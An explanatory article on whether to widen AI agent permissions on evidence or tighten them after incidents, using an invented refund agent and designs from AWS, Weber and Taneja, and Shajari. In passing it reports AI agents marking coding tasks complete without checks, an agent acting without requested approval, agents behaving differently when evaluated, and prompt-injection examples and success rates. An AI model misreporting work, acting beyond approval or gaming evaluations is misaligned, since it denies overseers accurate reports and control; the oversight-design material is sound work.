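# Loosening AI agent permissions on evidence or tightening them after incidents

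## What are the two approaches, and how do they differ?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. An organisation using an agent must decide how much it may do without human intervention. The organisation can grant few permissions at first and add more as evidence of reliability builds up (a narrow start), or grant many and remove some after something goes wrong (a broad start). Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the two directly, so arguments for either have to rely on designs, individual cases, calculations and measurements of parts of the problem.

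### Agents, tool calls and permissions

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a combination of instructions, a large language model that makes the decisions, and tools that connect the model to other systems. This definition excludes simple chatbots. Tools can fetch information or make changes, such as sending an email or updating a customer's record, and one agent can serve as a tool for another.

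An invented retailer has an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day. The model inside the agent only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text becomes an action through a process known as a tool call. The model receives a list of tool definitions and writes a structured request, which here contains the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount. The surrounding software, called the host, executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may then choose a next step.

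The host can check a model's request before executing it. If the host has a rule that no refund may exceed $50, it rejects a request for $1,000, whatever led the model to write it. Instructing the agent not to refund more than $50 is much weaker, because this works only as long as the model follows the instruction, and models do not reliably separate their instructions from the other text they read. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and send $1,000 to the customer's account, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

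An agent's permissions determine which tools and data it may use, within what limits, for how long and with whose approval. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. It also set out the rule of least privilege, under which every user and program gets only the access that its job needs. The main reason given was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, extends the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits AI agents fairly well.

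In practice, permissions are looser. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites the example of a classic access token for code repositories that gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can reach. An agent that only has to summarise bug reports would get all of these tools. A company that connects an agent this way has started with broad permissions, whether or not anyone there chose to.

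Companies gave human staff permissions by job role because no one could issue a person fresh access for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An AI agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out which permissions it needs when the task is assigned. The paper presents this as feasible but not yet ready for deployment.

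### Wider in one respect, narrower in another

"More" and "fewer" permissions are shorthand, because a permission has several dimensions. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder already had examples of most of them: a file that opens only on weekdays between nine and four, a payroll list that shows only salaries under $15,000, a record that changes only if two people agree. For the refund agent the dimensions look like this:

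- **Data:** it may read the order in question, but not the customer's other orders or card number.
- **Actions:** it may draft a refund, or issue one.
- **Amounts:** it may pay up to a limit per refund and up to a total per day.
- **Duration:** its access may be permanent or may expire. NCSC NZ's *Critical Controls*, advice from New Zealand's cyber security centre, recommends considering "just-in-time" access, which gives users privileged accounts only for a set period.
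- **Approval:** a person may have to agree to every refund, to the large ones, or to none.

The retailer can raise the limit per refund and lower the daily total on the same afternoon. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) combines the dimensions according to the stakes. It proposes standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects someone can easily reverse. For higher-stakes tasks, it proposes access that lasts only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. Much depends on which actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects with reasonable effort or expense, such as sending an email or deleting data without a backup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's scope should change as its task changes, and that wider access should need explicit authorisation each time.

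Checking permissions one at a time can still miss a danger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions that look harmless separately can be risky together, and that an agent with no access to sensitive data may be authorized to grant that access to someone else. A refund agent allowed to both issue refunds and edit customers' bank details can send money to a stranger, even though each permission has an ordinary use.

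Many products rely on approval prompts, which are requests for a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", the chatbot still created an email draft without asking them, apparently after an automatic review, and they found no way to turn that review off except by withdrawing the tool. ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, asked for approval of every action covered by a permission policy. However, earlier research that Michael and Roesner cite found that people who face too many prompts tend to grant too much, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) expects agents to inherit this problem from phone apps. A rule that a person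 must approve everything can therefore allow much more in practice than it seems to.

An organisation can also give an agent broad permissions inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live systems. The retailer could let its agent settle last month's requests against a copy of the order database without paying any customers.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Capability is what an agent can do, and permission is what the organisation lets it do. People often conflate the two and assume that a better model has earned more freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies these roles to the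 refund agent.

| User's role | What the user does | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps | A clerk works through the queue and asks for a summary of an order |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any point | Clerk and agent divide the queue, and the clerk can rewrite any decision |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work | The agent works through the queue and asks the clerk about odd cases |
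| Approver | Steps in for obstacles and consequential actions | The agent settles most cases, and a clerk signs off large refunds |
| Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent settles every case |

The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels, so the number of tools an agent has doesn't determine its level. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that has only a calculator and runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps checking with its user. A permission therefore has to cover both the tools and the supervision.

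Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, all of them at ExxonMobil, put capability and permission on two scales. The capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result on request, to C5, a system able to run a whole operation. The "allowed autonomy level" runs from A1 to A5:

- At A1 a person starts every task.
- At A2 the agent advises and people act.
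- At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way back or some other means of limiting the harm.
- At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- At A5 it makes its own decisions under policies that people wrote beforehand.

Capability limits the level a system can work at, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. Within that limit, the organisation picks a level according to risk. ExxonMobil's agent for repairing gaps in drilling data rates C4 but works at A3, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data. Another system, which answers engineers' questions about oil wells, rates C3 and works at A2. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

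Zheng and colleagues give no incident figures for either system, so the two cases show how a company assigns levels but not whether it assigned them well. The separation is still useful because it lets a company raise or lower a permission without testing the agent's abilities again. For example, the retailer might sensibly reduce its agent's permissions in December, even if the agent performs as well as it did in November, because half the staff who check refunds are on holiday.

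### Who has to make the case

The narrow start and the broad start differ in which permissions the agent has at first, what triggers a change, and who has the burden of proof. Under a narrow start, the agent begins with few permissions and gains more on evidence that it is reliable, and whoever wants the agent to have more access must make the case for it. Companies that do this formally define tiers, which are named sets of permissions, and promote or demote the agent between them.

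Under a broad start, the agent begins with many permissions and keeps them until an incident, in which its action causes harm or goes beyond what it was authorised to do. A careful organisation may also react to a near miss, which could have become an incident but was stopped or did no harm. Anyone who wants to reduce the agent's access must make the case, usually by citing an incident. If the retailer's managers are too busy to review anything, an agent with a narrow start therefore stays restricted, while one with a broad start keeps its many permissions.

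Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults" makes lack of access the normal condition, so that a designer must argue why something should be accessible. They reasoned that if a system wrongly refuses access, somebody will complain and the error will surface quickly, whereas normal use may never reveal access that was wrongly allowed. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, government advice for ordinary organisations, applies this by recommending that they give less access when in doubt, test it, and grant more later.

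The argument applies strongly to starting with broad permissions, because that approach only works if somebody notices the harm. The detection delay is the time between an agent's first harmful action and the moment its permissions are cut, and the agent keeps its full permissions throughout. The organisation must also be able to cut them. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that withdrawing permissions immediately can badly disrupt work in progress, while letting the user finish may be unacceptable. Present-day agents may not allow withdrawal at all. Michael and Roesner could not withdraw a folder permission from an existing session of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, and only six of the 21 mostly academic permission systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Closed products change fast, and a later version may behave differently, but a company that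 plans to tighten permissions after incidents should check beforehand whether it can.

Refusing access is not always safe, though. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci questions whether denying access is a safe default for connected devices, cars and planes, where refusing a command can itself be dangerous. For example, if an agent is refused permission to close a leaking valve, the leak continues. Refusing the refund agent permission to pay is mostly safe, because the customer can wait for a clerk.

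Most real policies mix the two rules. OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of large refunds, payments and other high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent’s reliability grows", so the agent starts with narrow permissions. It also tells developers to add guardrails, meaning automatic checks on what the agent receives and does, in response to the failures they encounter, which is tightening after the event. The two rules are compatible because an organisation can choose a rule for each kind of action and can later revoke permissions it has granted.

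### The refund agent's first month

Suppose the retailer starts by giving the agent narrow permissions. In the first week, the agent reads each request, looks up the order and recommends a decision, while a clerk makes every payment. The clerks record where they disagree with the agent. Customers wait as long as they did before, so the head of customer service, who had promised shorter queues, asks for the agent to be given more permissions. Finance wants to see the record first. In the third week, they agree to let the agent pay small refunds on its own, up to a daily total, when the courier has confirmed the return. Everything else still needs a clerk's approval, but some clerks now click "approve" without opening the order. By the end of the month, the agent has a modest permission, and the record supporting it is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes approvals that nobody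 checked.

With a broad start, the agent can from the first morning pay any refund that company policy allows, write to the customers and close the cases. People get their money within minutes, and most of the clerks move to other work. Nothing seems wrong until the third week, when an accountant finds that the agent has paid some customers twice because they wrote from two email addresses. Nobody knows when this began. The retailer stops the agent from paying, searches the logs, and argues about whether to restrict all refunds or only those with a second request on file. To recover the money, it has to write to customers who did nothing wrong.

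Without the accountant's discovery, the managers would have had a quiet month and happy customers. They could not have told from the complaints alone whether the agent had been paying people twice, because few customers complain about that.

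## How does loosening on evidence work?

An agent that starts with narrow permissions needs a rule for widening them. The retailer decided this in a meeting, where finance looked at two weeks of clerks' notes and agreed to small refunds. Some designers have written procedures that could replace such a meeting by setting out in advance what counts as evidence, how good it must be and when permissions should be withdrawn. The procedures are detailed, but their designers have published tests of only some of the parts.

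### A score that sets the tier

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post on the architecture blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one complete design. According to the post, most teams give an agent either full access, which is risky because agents fail unpredictably, or read-only access, which wastes most of what the agent could do. The design adds two tiers between these extremes and moves the agent up or down based on a score.

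The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions, so each new action pushes out the oldest. It is a weighted average of five measures:

- Accuracy (25%): whether tasks came out as expected.
- Safety (20%): whether the agent respected its boundaries and kept to permitted tools, and whether hostile content turned up.
- Consistency (20%): whether its pattern of tool use stayed stable.
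- Compliance (20%): whether it reasoned before acting and kept to its guardrails.
- Efficiency (15%): whether it avoided needless retries and waste.

Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. The last column below shows how the tiers apply to the refund agent.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
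| T1, Probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list only, with two tools visible | It looks up orders |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Can also write, but a person approves high-risk actions | It pays small refunds, and a clerk approves large ones |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Can execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review | It pays all refunds, and clerks look at the odd ones |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with audits only afterwards | It pays all refunds, and an auditor reads the logs |

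Promotion is slower than demotion. To move up, an agent must keep its score above the entry threshold for the whole 50-action window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the tier's range, where demotion happens, so an agent needs 76 to become Trusted and drops back at 71. Without the gap, an agent whose score wavered between 69 and 73 would keep changing tiers, and the clerks wouldn't know which refunds were waiting for them.

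"Slower" could still mean quick, since at 1,000 requests a day the refund agent would complete 50 actions in little more than an hour. Fifty actions may or may not be enough evidence. They would also include no writing, because an agent on Probation can only read and list. The retailer would be letting its agent pay small refunds based on evidence that it is good at finding orders.

### Why safety needs its own floor

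Suppose the refund agent scores 60 on safety and 95 on each of the other four measures. Safety has a weight of 20% and the other four together have 80%, so the total is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 95 = 12 + 76 = 88, well inside the Trusted range. Even with a safety score of zero, the agent would get 76 and stay Trusted. An agent that scores 100 on the other four measures needs only 80 on safety to reach the 96 points for full access.

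A weighted average lets good scores on one measure offset bad scores on another. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum score for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down to a lower access level at once, whatever its total. The AWS post doesn't suggest a minimum, so each company must choose its own, and a low one would allow agents that regularly overstep to get full access.

Operator rejections also limit an agent's safety score. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its score can't exceed 70. This limit has the least effect on the agents with the most permissions, because nobody approves actions beforehand in the Autonomous tier, so there is little to reject.

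The other trigger for immediate demotion is a detected prompt injection. The software compares each tool call with a list of known attack phrases, and a single match blocks the call and lowers the score. A customer could exploit this by writing a known attack phrase in a complaint. If the agent copies the complaint into the case notes, it may lose a tier without having done anything wrong. The retailer would be safe from that customer, but other customers would wait longer for their refunds.

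Automatic demotion is the main advantage of this design over restrictions managers improvise after an incident, because it can cut the detection delay to almost nothing. But it only works for faults the scoring can recognise. The refund agent that paid people twice used a permitted tool, stayed within its limit and behaved as it had the day before. Unless someone had thought to check for a second request from another email address, each duplicate payment would have counted as a success and raised the score.

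Loosening on evidence therefore depends heavily on how the system decides that a task succeeded. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 working sessions of AI coding agents. The agents had marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and 186 of those items (57.8%) had no test or other check between the edit and the mark. The work may still have been correct, and the software that searched for checks made some mistakes. But a company that counts a task as a success because the agent marked it "done" would be giving the agent more permissions largely on its own word. AWS partly addresses this by mixing invented cases with known right answers into a small share of the traffic. It then checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, which is easier to verify than the wording of a reply.

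### Enforcement outside the agent

Some checks in the AWS design, including the search for attack phrases, run inside the agent's process, and the post calls them first-pass filters. The tier takes effect at a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The gateway applies rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies, and denies any call that no rule permits, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

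In the Probation tier, one rule forbids all writing, executing and deleting, and it overrides any rules that would allow them. Promotion removes this rule and demotion restores it. The gateway also hides tools that the tier blocks, so the agent is unlikely to request them, and it refuses the request if the agent does. In an emergency, an operator can add one rule that denies everything, which typically takes effect within seconds.

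The design also gives a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain, so an agent on Probation can't get a refund paid by asking a Trusted agent to do it.

Updates need separate controls because a changed instruction can suddenly make a reliable agent unreliable. Whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, the new version must pass a set of tests that includes attacks. A single unauthorised tool call in any attack case blocks its release. If safety later falls below the required minimum in live use, the system demotes the agent and restores the last stable version.

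AWS presents all this as a template and publishes no results from using it, such as how many agents reached each tier, how often the system demoted one, or whether incidents became rarer. The weights and boundaries are starting values that a company would have to test for itself.

### Promoting one skill at a time

A single score for the whole agent combines largely unrelated skills. The refund agent may write excellent apologies but be poor at spotting fraud. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives each skill its own tier. A skill begins in an observation stage, in which the agent watches people work and produces nothing. In the "Sandbox" tier, the agent writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews every one. In "Draft", its outputs are intended for use, but a person approves each one before it has any external effect. In "Autonomous", the agent uses the skill on its own under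 continuous monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions.

To leave the observation stage, a skill needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on how often people correct the agent. The design divides a skill's outputs into successive windows of equal size. For a window W, the correction rate ρ(W) is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. After window t, a skill moves up one tier if and only if:

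ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃)  and  ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ  and  (no scorer, or Q = 1)  and  H = 1

For an agent to be promoted, its correction rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed limit τ. If the company has a validated tool for scoring quality, a set proportion of the outputs must also reach an acceptable score (Q = 1). A person must also have authorised the promotion, and the system must have a record of this (H = 1). In the AWS design, by contrast, the score sets the tier and no one has to approve the change.

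The first condition has an odd consequence. Take three skills of the refund agent, with invented correction rates and a limit of 5%:

| Skill | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 | Window 6 | When a person could promote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never |
| Writing to the customer | 10% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | After windows 4 and 5 |
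| Setting the amount | 20% | 14% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 4% | After windows 4, 5 and 6 |

The skill that never needed correction can't be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. The agent's letters to customers qualify for a while, but if the manager is on holiday during windows 4 and 5, the chance to promote that skill passes. The skill with the most errors stays eligible longest. A skill that fails, loses its tier and recovers would likewise be easier to promote than one that never failed. Weber and Taneja included the condition to detect real improvement despite normal variation, and they don't discuss this case. Replacing "less than" with "no more than" in the condition would allow the flawless skill to be promoted, although a good skill whose rate drifts between 1% and 2% could still miss promotion. It may be simpler to drop the condition for any skill that has stayed under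 the limit for several windows.

A more serious problem is that people stop checking. When the retailer's clerks began to click "approve" without opening the order, they made fewer corrections, which the rule counts in the agent's favor. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a careless reviewer. They recommend that companies monitor the reviewers too and plant occasional test cases. The retailer could add a refund with an obvious error to the queue each day and see whether a clerk catches it. But Weber and Taneja's promotion condition doesn't account for how well reviewers do on these tests, so a company would have to add that itself, for example by ignoring any window in which reviewers missed the planted errors.

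The system automatically demotes a skill when the skill's correction rate rises above a second limit, or when it classifies new requests as too different from familiar ones. To regain its tier, the skill must meet the whole promotion condition again, with a new authorisation. However, the correction rate is a weaker signal in the Autonomous tier, because people see and correct only exceptions there.

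The pilot tested parts of the system other than the promotion rule, so it provides no evidence for that rule. Weber and Taneja gave a language model 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and a second model graded the answers on six qualities. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had organised an expert's methods and style into reference material. When the prompts moved to a new subject, the grade fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. No skill moved up or down a tier, no person checked the graded answers, and there are no confidence intervals. The pilot suggests that software can detect a drop in quality and respond to it, at least when another model measures quality.

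### Evidence that no longer applies

Both of these designs rely on past performance, which is a poor guide once circumstances have changed. Suppose the retailer starts to sell concert tickets, which nobody can use after the concert. The agent's thousands of correct refunds for clothes don't show whether it can handle refunds for tickets.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a whole design on this distinction. Evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable:

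χₑ(t) = Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

A piece of evidence, such as a test result, is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired. It is applicable if the agent and its surroundings still meet the conditions under which the evidence was collected. Evidence that is both valid and applicable can support claims such as "this agent trades safely on its own". The company's policy then turns the supported claims into permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling that the agent's owner has set.

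An agent can therefore lose permissions without having changed or made a mistake. Shajari tested this with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and under normal market conditions the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state that the earlier evaluation hadn't covered, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The model, instructions, tools and credentials stayed the same. When the market returned to normal, the agent got its permissions back.

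Similarly, if the agent rewrites its own memory or learns a new skill, an evaluation of the previous version may not apply to the new one. AWS requires a new version to pass tests before release but doesn't describe returning the agent to Probation afterwards, so the agent's score can be based for a time on the actions of a version that no longer runs.

The same evidence can lead to different permissions under different policies. In another test, Shajari applied two policies to identical evidence after the market changed. The cautious policy withdrew live trading and set a $1,000 limit, while the other still allowed live trading up to $5,000. Two retailers with the same agent and the same record could reasonably make different decisions if one of them can afford to lose more.

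An agent may have permission for an order when it queues the order but lose that permission before the order reaches the front. Shajari's design numbers each version of the agent's permissions and stamps every approved action with the current number. If an order is stamped 41 and the permissions are now at version 42, the system rejects it, and the agent has to apply again. In a test that tightened permissions from version 1 to version 2, the outdated order never reached the simulated broker. The check was local, and a later change of permissions can't call back an order that an outside broker or bank has irrevocably accepted.

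These results come from 48 scenario tests of one trading program, written to confirm that the mechanism works as its designer intended. They don't measure how much harm the design prevents. The system also reacts only to changes that it observes and that somebody has listed as relevant. It correctly ignored a new colour theme on a dashboard, but it would also ignore a new kind of fraud if nobody had listed fraud as relevant to the agent's permissions.

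The tests also covered contraction and recovery, but Shajari says they didn't cover gradual expansion from a low starting point, which remains a proposal. It would widen permissions one dimension at a time, because a single trust score can't show that an agent is ready to trade small amounts of common shares but not to borrow money. The proposal also calls for caution about sandbox results, since successful practice trades may provide some evidence about an agent's strategy but little about real losses or how its orders affect prices. The retailer's replay of last month's requests has the same weakness, because fraudsters can't react in a replay to an agent that pays quickly.

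None of the three designs comes with a test that starts an agent with few permissions, grants it more on evidence, and measures whether it causes more or less harm as a result.

### What governments advise

Governments recommend similar steps in much less detail. In January 2026, Singapore announced a framework for organisations that use AI agents (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four elements: assessing and limiting risks upfront, meaningful human accountability, technical controls and user responsibility. Setting limits before an agent starts work is consistent with giving it narrow permissions at first, but it isn't a rule for when to widen them. Weber and Taneja count the framework among those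 that remain high-level. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are more specific about timing. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, has a passage headed "Progressive deployment". It recommends that organisations:

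- deploy an agent in phases with increasing access, and restrict its actions where necessary, for instance with a sandbox;
- increase its independence in small steps while people continue to oversee and understand it;
- evaluate it continuously to decide when to widen its scope and when to withdraw access after failures.

The stated reason is to limit the initial risk until operators and users know the agent's limitations better. On this view, a slow start also gives the staff time to learn. An agent might complete 50 good actions in an hour, but that is too little time for a clerk to learn where it tends to go wrong.

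The agencies also recommend restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly and lowering its trust score after anomalies. They say agents should never change their own privileges, and designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval. All this is compatible with the AWS design. But the agencies give no thresholds and illustrate their advice with invented scenarios, so it rests on professional judgement rather than measured results. They also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Shajari concedes that his own design has the same problem, since a test result can be authentic, current and applicable and still make the agent look better than it is.

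The agencies and AWS disagree about how much access an agent should eventually get. The top AWS tier gives an agent full access, with audits only afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. If the retailer follows this advice, its agent may eventually pay small refunds unsupervised, but a clerk will still have to approve large ones, however good the agent's record is.

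## How much evidence justifies a wider permission?

When the retailer's finance department agreed to small refunds, nobody worked out how much the clerks' notes could prove. Once the retailer decides how many wrong refunds it can tolerate, it can use statistics to calculate a minimum number of cases. In practice, the agent usually needs to exceed that minimum.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the refund agent fails on each request with probability p, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it handles n requests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run improbable, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. By the usual convention, it rules out every rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left over is the 95% upper limit:

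(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the limit to the refund agent's 1,000 requests a day, assuming they arrive around the clock.

| Requests without a failure | Time needed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 25.9% | 259 |
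| 50 | 72 minutes | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 7 hours | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 3 days | 0.1% | 1 |

The retailer can also work backwards from the number of wrong refunds it can accept. For one a day, it needs 3,000 clean requests. For only one a month, it needs about 90,000, which takes three months.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, do this calculation for agents that work on software. They also designed the Digital Apprentice, and their company makes such a permission system. They suggest tolerating a 10% failure rate for writing documentation, which takes 29 actions without a failure to support, 5% for ordinary system commands (59 actions) and 2% for changes to a program's business logic (149). A limit of 0.5% would take 598. For 13 kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords, they accept no record as sufficient, because an irreversible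 action can't be undone however good the agent's record is. These separate limits are only proposed, and the current product applies one threshold to every permission an agent can earn.

Their system resets the count to zero whenever a person rejects an action. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 reviews, on average, to reach 59 clean actions in a row. An agent that fails 1% of the time would need about 81.

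If the retailer waits for a clean streak, though, even an unreliable agent will eventually produce one by luck. An agent that fails 10% of the time would reach 59 successes in a row after about 5,000 actions on average, which is five days' work at the retailer. The 95% limit applies to a number of cases fixed in advance, not to the best stretch of a long record, so the retailer should choose the test period beforehand and count every failure in it.

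A 50-action window like the one in the AWS design has limited power for the same reason. It is good at exposing very bad agents, since an agent that fails 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of completing a given window without a failure. But an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 95% chance. At the retailer, the agent with the 1% failure rate would issue nine more wrong refunds a day than the one with the 0.1% rate.

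### What to expect after the promotion

A manager who signs a promotion probably wants to know how likely the agent is to fail next week. Answering this requires an assumption about the agent before it started work. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean actions, the chance that the next m are also clean is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

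After n clean actions, the chance of at least one failure in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). After 50 clean actions, the chance of a failure in the next 50 is 50/101, or about even. After three clean days at the retailer, the chance of a wrong refund is 1,000/4,001, or 25%, on the fourth day and 91% over the next 30 days.

After 50 clean actions, the chance that the next one fails is 1/52, or 1.9%. The upper limit of 5.8% is instead the highest failure rate that the record can't exclude.

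The uniform prior is pessimistic for an agent that has already passed tests, since it treats a 90% failure rate as just as likely as a 1% rate. If the retailer counts its tests as another 100 clean actions, the chance of a failure in the next 50 falls from about 50% to 25%. The data don't determine that figure of 100, so finance and customer service could reasonably disagree about it, though the disagreement matters less as the record grows.

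Small failure rates also add up. Taneja and Weber calculate that 1,000 unsupervised actions at a failure rate of 0.5% produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. Similarly, if a company tests 100 skills separately and all are slightly too unreliable to deserve promotion, about five will still pass.

The retailer should also count whole refunds rather than single tool calls. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a work on software engineering with agents, calculates that a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. The paper treats even this figure as optimistic, because one error can cause others.

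### Why a real record is weaker

These formulas assume that the agent's past requests are independent of each other and similar to its future ones. Neither assumption holds well. If the retailer recalls a faulty jacket and 50 customers return it on the same morning, the agent's 50 correct refunds count as closer to one success than to 50. Taneja and Weber therefore treat their numbers as minimums.

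Attackers don't arrive at random either. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt at prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A fraudster who gets nowhere with one message can rewrite it, so the agent's record with ordinary customers is a poor guide to how it will fare against him. The attempts also don't fit a model of independent trials, because independent attempts with a 17.8% success rate would have produced at least one success within 20 tries 98% of the time.

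Newer models resist these attacks better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. The same formula gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate, but only for attacks like those in the test.

A record can also stop applying when the agent or its surroundings change, and Shajari's design checks for such changes. Even with no change, a record collected under narrow permissions has no evidence about actions the agent couldn't take. Three thousand correct refunds under $50 don't show how the agent would handle a refund for a $900 television, and a higher limit would probably attract fraudsters who weren't interested in $50 refunds. Raising the limit in small steps keeps each new permission close to the existing evidence, but the first refunds above the old limit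 are always partly an experiment.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Clerks collect much of the retailer's evidence, and they miss some errors. Suppose the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and the clerks catch 40% of those errors. They will correct 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of refunds, so the agent will pass a 3% limit that it should fail. While the clerks are reviewing refunds, 30 wrong ones get through each day. After the promotion, when nobody checks refunds beforehand, 50 do.

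A clean record is weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors, because the upper limit on the error rate must be divided by the share of errors they catch. If they catch 40%, 300 reviews without a correction support a limit of about 2.5%, not 1%. Supporting a 1% limit would take about 750 reviews without a correction.

Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors to check reviewers, and the retailer can also use the results to correct the agent's score. If clerks catch eight of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40%, and dividing the 2% correction rate by 0.4 recovers the true 5%. But with only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 19% to 64%, so the agent's true error rate could be from about 3% to 10%. If they catch 80 of 200, that range narrows to between 4% and 6%.

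The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Any clerk who opens the order will notice a $5,000 refund for socks. The duplicate requests from a second email address are a better test, because the clerk has to search for them. And somebody must stop the payment when a clerk approves a planted error.

Taneja and Weber also raise a related difficulty in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. A count of approved actions puts an upper limit on the failure rate while a person is checking, but the company needs to know the rate once that person has gone. They know of no way to work out the second rate from the approvals alone. Planted errors help because they add information from outside the record. A second clerk could also investigate a random sample of approved refunds from scratch.

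### More than a success rate

Two agents with the same average can need very different permissions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
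- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how badly.

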